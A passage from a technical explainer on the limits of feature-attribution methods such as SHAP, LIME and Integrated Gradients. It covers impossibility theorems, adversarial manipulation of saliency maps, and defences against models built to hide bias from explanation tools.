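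The correction throws away a lot of information. Corrected scores are never negative and always sum to 1, so they don't show whether a feature raised the output or by how much. The toy lender's score is $500 + 2 \cdot \text{income} - 3 \cdot \text{debt}$. Knowing both income and debt guarantees that an applicant gets exactly 540 points, but knowing only one doesn't, so each gets a corrected score of $\tfrac12$. Both features would also get $\tfrac12$ for every other applicant and with any other non-zero coefficients.

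An analyst can treat numerical outputs within a chosen tolerance as the same, but the scores then depend on the tolerance. The 2024 paper specifies a tolerance of 0.5 for the tree. At that tolerance, 1 and $\tfrac32$ count as the same, so $x_2 = 1$ alone also guarantees a similar output, which contradicts the paper's own list of abductive explanations. The corrected scores then become $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) avoids the problem by requiring equal outputs.

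The other drawback is that corrected scores can be harder to compute. For some logic circuits, fast algorithms can compute ordinary Shapley values exactly, but computing the corrected ones is NP-hard, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. Corrected scores are easy to compute from a complete table of inputs and outputs, but with $n$ yes-or-no features that table has $2^n$ rows.

The 2026 overview therefore describes an approximation called nuSHAP. It adds features in random order and checks after each addition whether the known features guarantee the prediction. For complex models, it checks this only on a sample of inputs, so the guarantee holds only for that sample. If the sample is a table of training data in which no two rows share an income or a debt, each feature alone guarantees the prediction because no other row matches it, and all features get the same score.

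Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 data sets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a data set of iris flowers, but below 0.2 for three data sets and zero for handwritten digits. On the digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds per explanation and SHAP took 281, but nuSHAP was slower on the smallest data sets. The low overlap confirms that the tools measure different things, but it can't show which ranking is more useful.

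A less demanding repair in the 2024 paper is to run the ordinary SHAP software on the yes-or-no question of whether the model still makes the same prediction. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small decision trees already known to cause trouble. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one on 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified version never did. The modification doesn't guarantee correct rankings, however, because yes-or-no functions can have the same mismatches.

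### What an average contribution was meant to measure

A SHAP user can object that a Shapley value is an average contribution, and that nobody promised it would measure logical relevance. The critics consider this objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). They answer that if a crucial feature can score zero, it is hard to see how the scores could have a meaning that doesn't mislead the people who use them.

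The critics also cite claims by advocates of Shapley values. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The tree doesn't refute this, because the claim doesn't imply that a feature with a score of zero has no influence, and $x_2$ does influence the model's output, though only for inputs with $x_1 = 0$. But Štrumbelj and Kononenko also claimed that the contributions would reflect any effect the features might have on the output, and the zero for $x_1$ is a counterexample.

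The reply justifies the formula but not the way people use it. The alarm's switch gets an attribution of 0.17 because being switched on makes an alarm more likely, averaged over what else might be known. That is true, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the alarm was silent.

Logical relevance is not a neutral standard of importance either, because it takes into account every conceivable input, including ones that never occur, such as an applicant who has held a job for longer than they have been alive. A feature counts as relevant even if it could change the output in only one combination of feature values out of a million. Unless the analyst sets a tolerance, a feature that shifts the output slightly also counts as much as one that reverses a decision.

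### A positive score where the slope is negative

Many people who receive an attribution want to know which way to move a feature. A Shapley value can't tell them, as the earlier example of a positive score at the peak of a curve showed, and completeness causes the same problem for other methods. Take a model with one feature,

$$f(x) = 3x - 2x^2,$$

with an input of $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0. Completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0) = +1$, so every complete method gives the same answer. But the slope at $x = 1$ is $3 - 4 = -1$. Raising $x$ to 1.1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.88, and lowering $x$ to 0.9 raises it to 1.08. Someone who took the score as advice would move in the wrong direction.

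Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this is a general problem. They treat the user of an attribution as a statistician testing a hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the model's output rises as a certain feature increases within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, with the other features fixed, and the alternative is that the output falls. The user can apply any rule to the attribution for this one input, and the rule gives a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

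Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the worst case over all the models that fit the hypothesis. A perfect rule has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. A user who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1 - \tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$. The theorem states that with an attribution method that is both complete and linear, no rule does better than that:

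$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

An attribution method is linear here if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

The theorem needs two more assumptions. First, some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A single distant training example or a black image is enough to ensure this. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with linear pieces further away. Neural networks made of ReLU units can do this because they are piecewise linear.

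The proof relies on being able to change a model far from the input. For a single feature, the score is the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline, so changing the model near the baseline changes the score without affecting the model's behavior near the input. Consider four models that all output 1 at $x = 1$. Between 0.8 and 1.2, two rise with a slope of 1 and two fall with a slope of $-1$. Below 0.8, each follows a straight line to its output at the baseline, $x = 0$.

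| Behaviour near $x = 1$ | Output at the baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0 | +1 |
| Rises | 2 | −1 |
| Falls | 0 | +1 |
| Falls | 2 | −1 |

The score depends on the model's output at the baseline, not on whether the output rises or falls near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any score can accompany any local behaviour in this way. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same score. Because the user's rule gets the same score for both, it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $p$, so its specificity is at most $1 - p$ and its sensitivity is at most $p$.

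The argument covers any pair of local behaviours, so it also applies to whether the output responds to a feature at all. To show what is at stake, Bilodeau and colleagues quote Ruishan Liu and colleagues' (2021) analysis of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival.

### How often the direction is wrong

Because specificity and sensitivity refer to the worst case, a single pair of awkward models is enough to prove the theorem. A user might reasonably hope that awkward models are rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied an average case, with the models

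$$f(x) = a x^n - x,$$

where $n$ is at least 2 and $a$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The input is $x = 1$. If the baseline values average zero and their $n$th powers average between $\tfrac12$ and 1, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

For $n = 2$, the slope at $x = 1$ is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds $\tfrac12$. If the squares of the baseline values average $m$, the score is $a(1 - m) - 1$, which is positive only when $a$ exceeds $1/(1 - m)$, a value greater than 2. So for every $a$ between $\tfrac12$ and 2, the score is negative although the output rises with $x$. A standard normal number falls in that range 28.6% of the time.

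The proof assumes that the baseline averages zero. The published statement omits this condition, and the result can fail without it. With a single baseline at 0.8 and $n = 2$, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time, because a baseline so close to the input makes the score resemble a slope. The "quarter of the time" figure applies to one family of curves with a spread-out baseline and is not a general error rate for SHAP.

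Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular data sets (wine origins, credit approvals, chess endings, *E. coli* proteins and abalone ages) and three image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10). For each data set they trained 10 networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test inputs per network. To establish the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs.

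In the recourse task, the user had to decide whether increasing or decreasing a feature gave the higher output on average, and guessed "increase" if the score was above a threshold. In the spurious-feature task, the user had to decide whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature, and said yes if the magnitude of the score was above a threshold. Trying 40 thresholds for each task showed the trade-off between false alarms and correct detections.

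| Method | Data in tables | Images |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Close to random guessing in almost all cases | Close to random guessing |
| Integrated Gradients | Often close to random guessing, depending on the baseline | Close to random guessing |
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME | Sometimes much better than guessing, sometimes no better | Close to random guessing |

Integrated Gradients generally did better with every feature in the baseline set to its minimum than with every feature set to its average, but a user could not have known this in advance from the data.

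Both tasks concern small changes near the input, so they favour methods that measure such changes. The results show that SHAP and Integrated Gradients are bad at something people use them for, but not that they fail at comparing an input with a baseline. The image results are harder to interpret, because even the plain gradient failed on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks for tabular data are simpler, which makes their gradients more informative. Another possible reason is that one pixel hardly affects the output of an image network. When the researchers tried smaller changes, the output sometimes didn't change at all within the computer's numerical precision, which leaves little for any method to detect.

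### What the theorem leaves open, and asking the model directly

Attribution scores can be reliable when more is known about the model. If the model is linear, all of the methods recover its behaviour exactly. If a bank's model is monotonic in income, its output either only rises or only falls as income rises, whatever the other features are. A positive score from Integrated Gradients or from Shapley values with a single baseline then shows that the output rises with income, provided the applicant's income is above the baseline. Knowing only that there is a limit on how steep the model can be is not enough, because the proof still works with models that respect such a limit.

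The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete and reliably shows how the model responds to sufficiently small changes. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients don't reliably show this even for very small changes, because they still depend on the distant baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but leave it to future work. The existing theorem already covers these values if the features are independent.

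The theorem also assumes that the user sees the attribution for only one input. With attributions for two nearby inputs and the same baseline, the user could add up the scores for each and subtract one total from the other. By completeness, the baseline's output cancels, leaving the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs, which the user could get more directly by running the model on both.

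Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then querying the model. For $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$, the outputs at 0.9 and 1.1 show which way to move $x$. In the two-feature tree, queries show that changing $x_1$ raises the output from 1 to $\tfrac32$ and changing $x_2$ leaves it at 1, which the Shapley values obscured.

The approach comes with a guarantee if the analyst knows a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. Suppose the question is whether the output changes by at least $\epsilon$ anywhere within a distance $\delta$ in one direction. If it does, it must also differ from its original value at all points within $\epsilon/L$ of that place. Bilodeau and colleagues query $n$ random points and report a sensitive feature if any output differs. This never raises a false alarm, and they give its sensitivity as

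$$1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. This assumes that the sensitive stretch isn't at the end of the range, where it is half as wide and the same sensitivity takes about twice as many queries. Three evenly spaced queries would do even better, because they can't all miss the sensitive stretch. By comparison, SHAP used 500 coalitions and 100 background rows in the experiments on tabular data, or up to 50,000 model runs per input.

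Direct querying takes far more queries when many features change together. For 10 features, such as 10 pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 random queries give a sensitivity of over 90%, again assuming that the sensitive region is away from the edges. If the output changes only when all 10 features are near the end of their range, random sampling needs more than 20 million queries. A grid with three values per feature finds every such region with $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ queries, but each further feature triples the number. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no way of choosing the queries avoids this exponential growth if the analyst knows only the limit $L$ about the model, and even a useful value of $L$ is hard to obtain for most trained networks.

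## How small changes to an input can change its explanation

Two inputs that look identical to a person and get the same prediction from a model can get very different attributions. Measurement noise can cause this by accident, but someone who can edit the input can also search for a change that causes it. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, give the example of a docter who uses a saliency map of a pathology image to decide where to take a biopsy. An attacker who slightly alters the image could draw the doctor's attention to the wrong place without changing the diagnosis, so nobody would have an obvious reason to check.

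### The attacker's problem

Suppose the attacker wants feature $j$ to look unimportant. They need a change $\delta$ to the input that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; |\phi_j(x+\delta)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ |f(x+\delta) - f(x)| \le \tau.$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change too small to notice, and $\tau$ keeps the prediction almost the same.

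This can be very easy if the attribution is a plain gradient. Take

$$f = x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000\,x_2).$$

The slope for $x_1$ is always 1, and the slope for $x_2$ is $10\cos(1000\,x_2)$. At $x_2 = 0$ the slope for $x_2$ is 10, so judged by the gradient, $x_2$ appears ten times as important as $x_1$. If the attacker raises $x_2$ to about 0.0016, the output changes by 0.01, but the slope for $x_2$ falls to 0 and $x_1$ appears to be the only feature that matters.

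This attack does not work on Integrated Gradients. With a baseline of zero, its score for $x_2$ is $0.01\sin(1000\,x_2)$, the amount that $x_2$ adds to the output. The change raises this score from 0 to 0.01, its maximum.

The protection depends on the two features acting separately. Let the ripple depend on the difference between them instead:

$$f = x_1 + 0.01\sin\bigl(1000(x_1 - x_2)\bigr).$$

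At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1. Raising $x_2$ by about 0.0031 takes the sine through half a cycle and back to zero, so the output is again exactly 1. The scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are:

| Method | At (1, 1) | At (1, 1.0031) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 11 and −10 | −9 and 10 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 11 and −10 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 1.008 and −0.008 | 1.000 and 0.000 |

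Before the change, the straight line from the baseline to the input runs along a crease where the slopes are steep and opposite. Afterwards, the line drifts slightly away from the crease, and the steep slopes along the line cancel out. Completeness holds before and after the change, since $11 - 10 = 1 + 0$, so a completeness check would not detect the attack. The Shapley values hardly change because they are computed from the model's outputs, and the ripple never changes an output by more than 0.01.

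### Attacks on image classifiers

The first attacks of this kind on image classifiers date from 2017. Ghorbani and colleagues repeatedly nudged every pixel value in whichever direction made the saliency map less like the original. After 300 steps, they looked at the altered images that still had the original label and kept the map that differed most from the original. This search gets stuck in a network of ReLU units because the slopes are constant within each flat piece and don't indicate which way to go. The team therefore replaced the ReLU units with a smooth approximation during the search, then tested the altered images on the original network.

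The attacks targeted the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a reference input. The main experiment used SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, and 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. A second experiment used a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

Even random changes had a large effect. For all three methods, randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, left an average overlap of less than 30% between the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after. The deliberate attacks reduced the overlap much further, without changing the label or significantly changing the network's confidence. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack. In one photograph of a trailer truck, an attack shifted the focus of every method's map to a cloud above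 the truck.

The 30% figure makes the random changes sound worse than they look. Random noise reshuffles the ranking within small patches of an image but, according to the paper's appendix, does not substantially change the map's overall shape. The attack that moved the map's centre of mass is more worrying, because a person would see that kind of change and act on it.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. They searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

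$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the saliency map, $h^t$ is the map the attacker wants, $g$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two aims. In this way they gave a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat. Another image got a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

They tried the attack on 100 images for each of six methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, and it worked on all six. Every image kept its classification, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001. Most tests used the VGG-16 network, but three other architectures gave comparable results for the gradient. Much as in the example with the crease, Integrated Gradients failed even though the researchers had checked that its scores approximately added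 up.

Explanations of image classifications are particularly easy to change because images have so many inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a single unit that applies a curved function to a weighted sum of its inputs. If the $d$ weights are equal and their squares sum to 1, each weight is $1/\sqrt{d}$, and changing every input by $\epsilon$ moves the sum by $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the sum moves by $388\epsilon$, compared with $55\epsilon$ for a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels. In their experiments, the CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack. The example accounts only for the size of the change, because with a single unit the output's slopes with respect to the inputs all grow or shrink by the same factor and the features keep their ranking. Changing the ranking takes at least two units whose functions curve in different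 places.

### Curvature

A model's explanation can change while its output stays the same, just as the uphill direction can change while a hiker stays at the same height. The steepest way uphill is at right angles to the contour line, so it turns whenever the contour bends. In a model, the inputs that share one output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker can change a gradient-based explanation by moving the input along this surface to a point where the gradient has a different direction.

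In the first sine example, the attacker can keep the output exactly constant by lowering $x_1$ by 0.01 while raising $x_2$ by 0.0016. This moves the input about 0.01 along the contour and turns the gradient by 84 degrees. At its sharpest, the contour bends like a circle with a radius of 0.0001.

Dombrowski and colleagues turned this picture into a bound. Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at the input $p$, scaled to length 1. If $p$ and $q$ lie on the same surface, then

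$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, q),$$

where $d(p, q)$ is the length of the shortest path between them within the surface and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's largest principal curvature, which measures how sharply it bends in its most curved direction. For a circle, the curvature is 1 divided by the radius.

The bound can be very loose. In the sine example, it allows a change of about 102, but the actual change is 1.34, and two vectors of length 1 can't differ by more than 2. The bound guarantees a stable gradient only when the curvature times the distance is well below 2. Two nearly identical images can also be far apart along a crumpled surface, so the bound may allow a large change in the gradient's direction even when the visible change is small.

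### Smoothing the explanation

A network of ReLU units has flat surfaces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed rounding off the kinks by replacing each ReLU with the softplus function,

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr).$$

The softplus function is almost identical to a ReLU when $\beta$ is large and bends much more gradually when $\beta$ is small. The largest curvature is provably at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the network's weights, so lowering $\beta$ lowers the limit on how far the gradient can turn.

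For example, suppose an attacker moves a single unit's input from $-0.01$ to $0.01$. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. The slope of a softplus rises from 0.27 to 0.73 if $\beta = 100$, but only from 0.4975 to 0.5025 if $\beta = 1$.

The replacement applies only to the explanation, so the original network still makes the predictions. In the experiments, a $\beta$ of around 1 largely restored the original maps of manipulated images and made new attacks less successful, even those aimed at the smoothed map. SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies, gave similar protection. For a network with one layer, the two methods are equivalent if the noise has the right distribution. But SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, compared with one for softplus smoothing.

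The drawback is that the smoothed map explains a slightly different network. At an input of $-0.01$, the real unit is inactive, so a tiny change to its input doesn't affect its output, but the smoothed unit has a slope of about one half.

### Whether the explanation or the model is at fault

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) argues that an explanation is valid around an input only if it stays roughly constant for similar inputs. By that standard, all the manipulated maps show a fault in the explanation methods.

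Ghorbani and colleagues disagree, although they designed some of the attacks. They argue that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. A saliency map measures how the network responds to tiny changes around one input. The attack changes that input, and the new map correctly measures the response at the new one. The first sine example supports them. The slope for $x_2$ is 10 in one place and 0 in the other, so an explanation that gave the same slope in both would be wrong about at least one of them.

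In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model gets robust explanations without extra measures. Smoothing can make a fragile model's explanations more robust, but it can also make them less faithful. Tan and Tian prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and support it with experiments on six explanation methods.

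How much the loss of faithfulness matters depends on the size of the input change that the user cares about. In the sine example, SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.005 gives $x_2$ a score of practically zero everywhere. That score describes the effect of changing $x_2$ by 0.1 well. It is wrong for a change of 0.0001, but hardly anyone who reads an attribution is asking about a change that small. The reply therefore shows that the gradient measures the network's slopes correctly, but this does not help the doctor with the altered pathology image, because the manipulated map can be accurate about the slopes and still point to the wrong place for a biopsy.

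### Bounds for methods that remove features

Shapley values barely moved in the second sine example, and Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a general bound on how far they can move. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. For Shapley values with a single baseline or with marginal sampling,

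$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\; L\,\|x - x'\|,$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The proof is short. When the input moves, the value of every coalition changes by at most $L\|x - x'\|$. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two coalition values, so it changes by at most twice that. Combining $d$ such changes into one length gives the factor $\sqrt{d}$.

In the second sine example, $L$ is about 14.9 and the bound is 0.13. The Shapley values moved by 0.012, while the Integrated Gradients scores moved by 14. A removal method is stable if the model has no steep slopes, but a gradient is stable only if the slopes change slowly. In the first sine example, the slope for $x_2$ never exceeds 10, but the rate at which it changes reaches 10,000.

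Conditional Shapley values have a weaker guarantee, because changing the known features also changes the plausible values of the missing ones. Lin and colleagues replace $L$ with $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest possible size of the output and $M$ measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features shifts as the known features change. $M$ is zero when the features are independent. For two normally distributed features with a variance of 1, $M$ is about 1.1 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 5 at a correlation of 0.99, by their formula. When two features are almost identical, a tiny change in one can completely change the likely values of the other.

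Lin and colleagues describe the bounds as conservative. The steepest slope anywhere in a neural network can be very large and takes a lot of computation to find, and for a photograph with 50,176 pixels as features, $2\sqrt{d}$ is 448. The bounds are more useful as a guide to which models will have stable scores. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps a network's weights small, also limits its slopes. In experiments on wine quality and handwritten digits, networks trained with more weight decay had Shapley values that changed less when the input changed. Combining the coalition values in another way would not help much, because the factor $2\sqrt{d}$ applies to every linear rule that keeps each score between the feature's smallest and largest contributions.

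### The costs of newer defences

If stable explanations require a stable model, one defence is to train the model to be stable. One approach adds a penalty for curvature to the training objective. Another, adversarial training, trains the network on inputs altered to make it fail. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, report that training with an explicit curvature penalty takes roughly four times as long as ordinary training. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, add that adversarial training may lead to an arms race with attackers. Their alternative, R2ET, trains the network to keep the ranking of its top features stable, without generating attacks. An earlier version of that work, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), acknowledges that R2ET does not consistently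 beat other defences, because it optimises a bound on the ranking's stability rather than the stability itself.

Adversarial training also changes a network's explanations. If an attacker can move each input value by $\epsilon$, the worst attack raises the network's error by approximately $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes. Training against such attacks therefore penalises that sum, which tends to push many individual slopes towards zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses this to explain why adversarially trained networks have sparse, clean-looking maps. Because the training produces a different network, the cleaner map is not evidence of how the original network made its decisions.

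Mehrpanah and colleagues get a similar benefit by training with a larger learning rate, which means taking bigger steps when adjusting the weights. Big steps tend to overshoot narrow valleys in the training objective, so training settles in flatter regions. The researchers prove that, under conditions that include a smooth objective, this flatness also lowers the input curvature that attackers exploit. ReLU networks don't have a smooth objective, so for them the evidence is experimental. On a small subset of ImageNet, the method made gradient maps more robust, with competitive accuracy and very little extra training time.

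The benefit often does not extend to attention maps, which people use to explain transformers. A transformer gives each part of the input an attention weight, and the weights sum to 1. If nearly all the weight is on one part, a small change to the input can shift it to another. Larger learning rates let the weights become more concentrated, which can make attention maps less stable. Removing the rule that the weights sum to 1 restored the benefit, but Mehrpanah and colleagues present this as a test of their hypothesis rather than a finished remedy. Softplus smoothing may also do little for transformers, which usually have smooth activation functions already.

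A less demanding option is to average the maps from several methods. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes an attack on Guided Backpropagation that succeeded against that method but had much less effect on the average of three others. The attack targeted only one method, and an attacker who knew about the average could optimise against it instead.

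None of these defences guarantees that a particular map is safe. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide a guarantee for individual pixels. They add random noise to an image 100 times and record whether each pixel ranks in, say, the top 30% of the map. If the result is consistent enough, the pixel gets a certificate. Its status in the smoothed map then cannot change, with 99.9% confidence, under any alteration whose total size is below

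$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, $\tau = 0.75$ is the required level of agreement and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The total size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

That radius is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by the maximum Ghorbani and colleagues allowed produces a change with a total size of about 12. The certificate also covers only whether a pixel is in the top group, not its score. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier certificates for relying on heavily smoothed classifiers and often being too conservative. They find that milder smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy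 and stability.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five image classifiers and found that, even with the small radius, the share of certified pixels differed sharply between methods. When the methods scored the pixels directly, almost no pixels were certified under the plain gradient, gradient times input, Guided Backpropagation or Integrated Gradients. Many more were certified under layer-wise relevance propagation and under RISE, which hides random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, weighted by the model's output.

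But a stable map can be uninformative. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) notes that an attribution can be very stable while pointing to a misleading region. When Anani and colleagues computed maps at the network's last spatial layer instead of at the pixels, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation were among the most stable methods. The researchers then combined four photographs into a grid and checked whether the certified pixels fell on the photograph of the class being explained. For these two methods, the pixels did so about as often as chance would predict, because on one of the networks the maps had almost the same grid pattern whatever the image showed.

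## Why explanations can hide a model's behaviour, and what defences achieve

An attacker who alters an input changes only that input's explanation. A model's owner can manipulate explanations much more widely, because the owner decides how the model responds to the unusual inputs that explanation software sends it, and often supplies the background data too. This matters most when the explanation is used as evidence, as when a lender shows a regulator a SHAP chart in which race seems to have little effect.

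### Answers that real cases leave open

LIME and many SHAP estimators explain a model partly from its outputs on made-up inputs. LIME creates these inputs by adding random noise to each feature separately, and marginal SHAP creates them by combining feature values from different people. As the home-ownership example showed, changing a model's outputs on impossible inputs can change its marginal Shapley values without changing its predictions for real people.

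A similar example with only one impossible combination will help to compare the defences. Let $a = 1$ mean that a loan applicant draws a state pension and $b = 1$ that the applicant is over 60. Nobody under 60 draws the pension, so the combination $(1, 0)$ never occurs. The other three are equally common, and for all of them the model's risk score equals $a$. If $w$ is the model's output for the impossible combination, the marginal Shapley values for a pensioner are

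$$\phi_a = \frac12 + \frac{w}{6}, \qquad \phi_b = \frac16 - \frac{w}{6}.$$

With $w = 1$, the pension gets all of the credit, $\tfrac23$. With $w = -3$, the pension gets 0 and age gets $\tfrac23$.

A model's owner can exploit the freedom to choose $w$. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a thoroughly biased model can have LIME and SHAP explanations that look innocuous.

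SHAP scores also depend on the choice of background data. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) report in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* that this choice alone can shrink a sensitive feature's score by up to 90%.

### Realistic replacement values

The experiments suggest that keeping queries close to real data partly fixes off-distribution manipulation, although Sarpong and Commey call it "the fix".

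Most experiments on hiding a model's behaviour use models built so that the right answer is known. The model's decisions on real data depend entirely on one sensitive feature, so a good explanation should rank that feature first. The usual data sets are COMPAS (6,172 Florida defendants with scores for their risk of reoffending), German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) and Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities). These cases are easy in one respect, because a real lender's bias would probably be weaker and mixed with legitimate considerations.

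In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) replaced the random noise in LIME and the background values in SHAP with the output of data generators. A generator learns from the training data which values tend to occur together, so it seldom pairs a large house with a tiny price. To make the test harder, the researchers let the manipulated models use the same generators.

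With two of the three generators, LIME recovered the sensitive feature much more often on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. Many features in that data set are shares of a population that must add up to one, and the generators probably did not reproduce such strict constraints. The third generator, a neural network, made LIME easier to fool than before. SHAP improved less than LIME, perhaps because it still mixes generated values with original ones, which can produce implausible combinations.

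An examiner without a manipulated model to practise on would struggle to know which generator to trust. As a side effect, the new sampling also considerably changed LIME's explanations of ordinary models, though it hardly changed SHAP's.

In experiments, IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by sampling, was fairly hard to fool even without a generator. One likely reason is that IME takes its replacement values from real rows, while the SHAP set-up used cluster centres, which need not resemble any real person. This resistance is not guaranteed, because exact marginal values also depend on $w$.

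Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models, because their defence needs it. They also point out that a few explanations that expose the sensitive feature would be enough to alert an inspector, who therefore doesn't have to recover every case.

### Explanations restricted to plausible inputs

Another approach, which RelShap also takes, keeps the marginal calculation but throws out the implausible inputs. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, define the value function as

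$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z\bigr],$$

where $Z$ is the region of plausible inputs. They call the method ManifoldShap. In the pension example it drops $(1, 0)$ and gives $\tfrac23$ to the pension and 0 to age, whatever $w$ is. Conditional values also ignore $w$, but they give $\tfrac1{12}$ to age because age is correlated with the pension.

Under this method, if two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $Z$, the value of each coalition differs by at most $\delta$, so no Shapley value can differ by more than $2\delta$. This holds however the models behave outside $Z$.

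In a simulation, Taufiq and colleagues used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that depended on only one of them for 99.9% of the data. They then altered the model outside the region containing those data. Marginal Shapley values ranked the wrong feature first for more than 50% of 500 inputs, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap. On manipulated models for COMPAS and Communities and Crime, ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked a decoy feature first.

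These results make the defence look more effective than it would be in practice, because the researchers used the same estimate of $Z$ to build the manipulated models and to defend against them. An outside examiner would have to estimate $Z$ independently, and a mismatch would let the owner still exploit some inputs that the examiner considers plausible.

Robustness can also make explanations less accurate. Even with an unaltered model, ManifoldShap ranked the wrong feature first for 4% of inputs, while marginal values never did. A smaller region gives more protection but discards more of the comparisons that distinguish one feature from another. When two features are always equal, no such comparisons remain, and ManifoldShap gives both the same credit, as conditional values do.

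Weighting each output by how common the input is, instead of cutting off the rare inputs, can produce badly wrong explanations. Taufiq and colleagues take two independent, normally distributed features and the model $f = e^{x_1^2/2}$. Multiplying $f$ by the density of the data cancels $x_1$ and leaves a function of $x_2$ alone, so the explanation gives zero credit to $x_1$, the only feature the model uses.

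### Screening the model's answers

An examiner can also keep the usual queries and check whether the answers are suspicious. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, compare each answer with the model's answers on similar real cases. The score for a query is

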